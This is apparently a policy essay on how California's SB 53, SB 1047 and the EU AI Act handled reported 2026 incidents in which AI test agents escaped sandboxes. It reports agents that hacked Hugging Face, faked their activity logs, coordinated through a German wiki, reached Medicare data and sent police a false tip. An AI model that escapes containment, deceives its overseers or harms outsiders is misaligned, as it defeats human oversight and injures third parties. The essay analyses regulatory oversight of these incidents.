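Hugging Face detected the intrusion around 13 July, announced it on 16 July and told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI said it had not known about the attack until Hugging Face announced it, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*.

California's AI law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. An official of the state's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

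SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that this category applied. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The agents were taking a hacking test, which isn't quite the same as a test designed to provoke deception. The state evidently read the law narrowly.

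This gap was partly deliberate. While the bill was before the legislature, lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. San Francisco Public Press described the change under the heading "no harm, no need to report". That is a poor rule for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because a harmless escape is the sort of warning a government needs.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. It is much harder to say whether an audit would have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment. Critics objected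 to the bill's safety rules, and also to the new liability it would have created and its requirement that cloud companies check their customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them privately about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

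The companies briefed the Commission, whose law had a broad duty to report, while California's law required nothing of OpenAI. This is some of the better evidence that an AI law affected what a developer did. It isn't conclusive, because the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August, and a company about to come under a new regulator may want to seem cooperative whatever the law requires. The briefings also gave the Commission little advance notice, since the public soon found out too.

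Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it did, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Others point out that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the European market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

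If the exemption covers such tests, the Act has the weakness Yampolskiy saw in rules that begin at release. If the official is right, the duty begins when a model gets out, which is better but still leaves the testing unregulated.

Older laws were no clearer. Hugging Face, as the victim, had the same duties to report a breach of personal data as if a person had attacked it. But American hacking law requires intent, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* suggests that negligence may fit better, since OpenAI chose to switch off the models' safeguards and run the models in an environment that couldn't contain them.

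### The wiki, the code library and the Medicare portal

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a German website for programmers, and used it to leave messages for one another. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The case became public in early September, and on 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it.

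The spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived. If OpenAI filed it before journalists had the story, the law probably gave the Commission information it would not otherwise have had. If not, the Commission may have learned of the incident from the newspapers. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that he insisted a report must be more than a formality.

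OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, involving RubyGems, a library of shared code for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a spokesman as saying that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, so OpenAI may not have broken any rule. But this lets companies judge for themselves what is serious, and they will sometimes judge in their own favour.

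California alleges that in June OpenAI's models also reached non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The news didn't break until 23 September. SB 53 didn't require a report of this incident either, because again nobody was injured. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

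The Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers such incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. Anthropic's model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents did much less damage than the intrusion at Hugging Face, but in each case a system did something to outsiders that nobody had asked it to do.

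Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI and the outside investigators it let in. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local also reports that they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. These terms support the complaint Branch (2026) had made in July, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, that developers largely decide for themselves how incidents are disclosed.

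### What the authorities did next

By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, which can be fined under the Act for withholding information or giving false answers. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient. By October the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had not announced a breach or a fine when the requests became public.

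MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI at the start of August, telling it to keep all records of the intrusion. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

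California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the strongest American response when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

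The suit rests on California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which dates from the nineteenth century. Legislators wrote neither with AI in mind. California also has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and the state's decision to use older laws instead reflects a little poorly on it. But the suit also shows that a government doesn't always need a new statute to act against a new technology.

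IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of OpenAI's two legal entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for the company. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. But the more serious threats are the orders Bonta has requested, which would require OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from unsafe practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

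The suit also shows why a broad duty to report matters. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in the autumn, and complains that the company answered with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If SB 53 had covered every escape from a test environment, the state should already have had a list of them, and OpenAI would have committed an offence by leaving one off.

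Four days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They couldn't have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations in Bonta's suit.

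### Pauses that no law ordered

The most visible change in the companies' conduct was that they stopped some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training. It then shelved the October release of a new model, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

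No statute required the companies to restrain themselves. They did so even though it put them at a disadvantage in a race. But each company decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had no power to check whether it was ready.

The law may have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's decision to pause. By the time the company announced its first pause, 15 attorneys general had told it to keep its records and the Commission had gained the power to fine it. Carrying on as before might have looked reckless to a judge. But OpenAI might also have paused simply because its agents had attacked another business and it didn't want them to do so again. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each motive mattered, and some people inside it probably can't either.

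Companies' promises didn't predict the pauses very well. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later it paused some work anyway. Dropping the pledge still mattered, because in a closer race critics could have held the company to a definite commitment.

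SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it for failing to. But the developer can change the framework whenever it likes, including by withdrawing promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Stronger laws, or fewer

The federal government spent much of this period trying to weaken state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general asked Congress to reject a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden these laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told officials to look at withholding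 some broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered burdensome.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Preemption takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that existing federal law already overrides the state's. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. The order could still discourage a small state from passing an AI law that it would have to defend in court, and a count of laws struck down wouldn't include laws that were never passed. Another risk is that Congress will replace strict state AI laws with a weaker federal one, as it did to state spam laws with CAN-SPAM. As of September 2026 there was no comprehensive federal AI law.

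OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

This proposal would fill the most obvious gap, and it would have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the agents reached internal datasets there. But its wording sets two conditions, and messages left on a public wiki or a false tip to the police compromise nothing confidential, so developers might not have to watch for either. The proposal also leaves out the outside audits that were in SB 1047. Helping to draft the definition can be as useful to a company as opposing regulation, so regulatory capture is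 possible even when a company supports the law. Legislators could accept OpenAI's support and write a broader definition themselves.

### Too early to judge?

The best defence of these laws is that they are new. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step. They think it should ease a version of Collingridge's dilemma by producing evidence for better laws later. California still has to settle which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials will sort incident reports.

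By that standard, the law's first year was disappointing, judging by the public record. The evidence about the Hugging Face breach came from the victim, OpenAI and its invited investigators, and an attorney general's subpoena. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

California's law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Officials may have learned a good deal from them. The law also sets a minimum standard for safety practices. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* notes that competition could tempt some big companies to drop practices they had adopted voluntarily.

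The excuse that the laws were new is strongest for New York, whose law starts in January 2027, and fairly strong for the EU, whose powers were four months old in December. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, and the first large fine under it, €50 million against Google, came eight months later. If the Commission worked at the same speed, it would issue its first fine under the AI rules around April 2027. The excuse is weaker for SB 53's definition of an incident, which won't cover an escape in which nobody is hurt unless the legislature changes it.

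Several official acts would refute the claim that AI laws are theatre. The Commission could use its power to require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and the developer could comply. California could penalise a company for breaking its own published framework. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its test models properly isolated and appoint someone to check. A fine would be weaker evidence, since a company can pay it and carry on as before.

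The most convincing evidence that a law was working would be fewer escapes. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, or about two in every 100,000. Even if a stricter law did nothing to change that rate, another 140,000 tests would produce one escape or none about one time in five by chance. Regulators would need both the number of tests and the number of escapes from every large developer, and none of the laws in force in 2026 clearly required companies to supply both.
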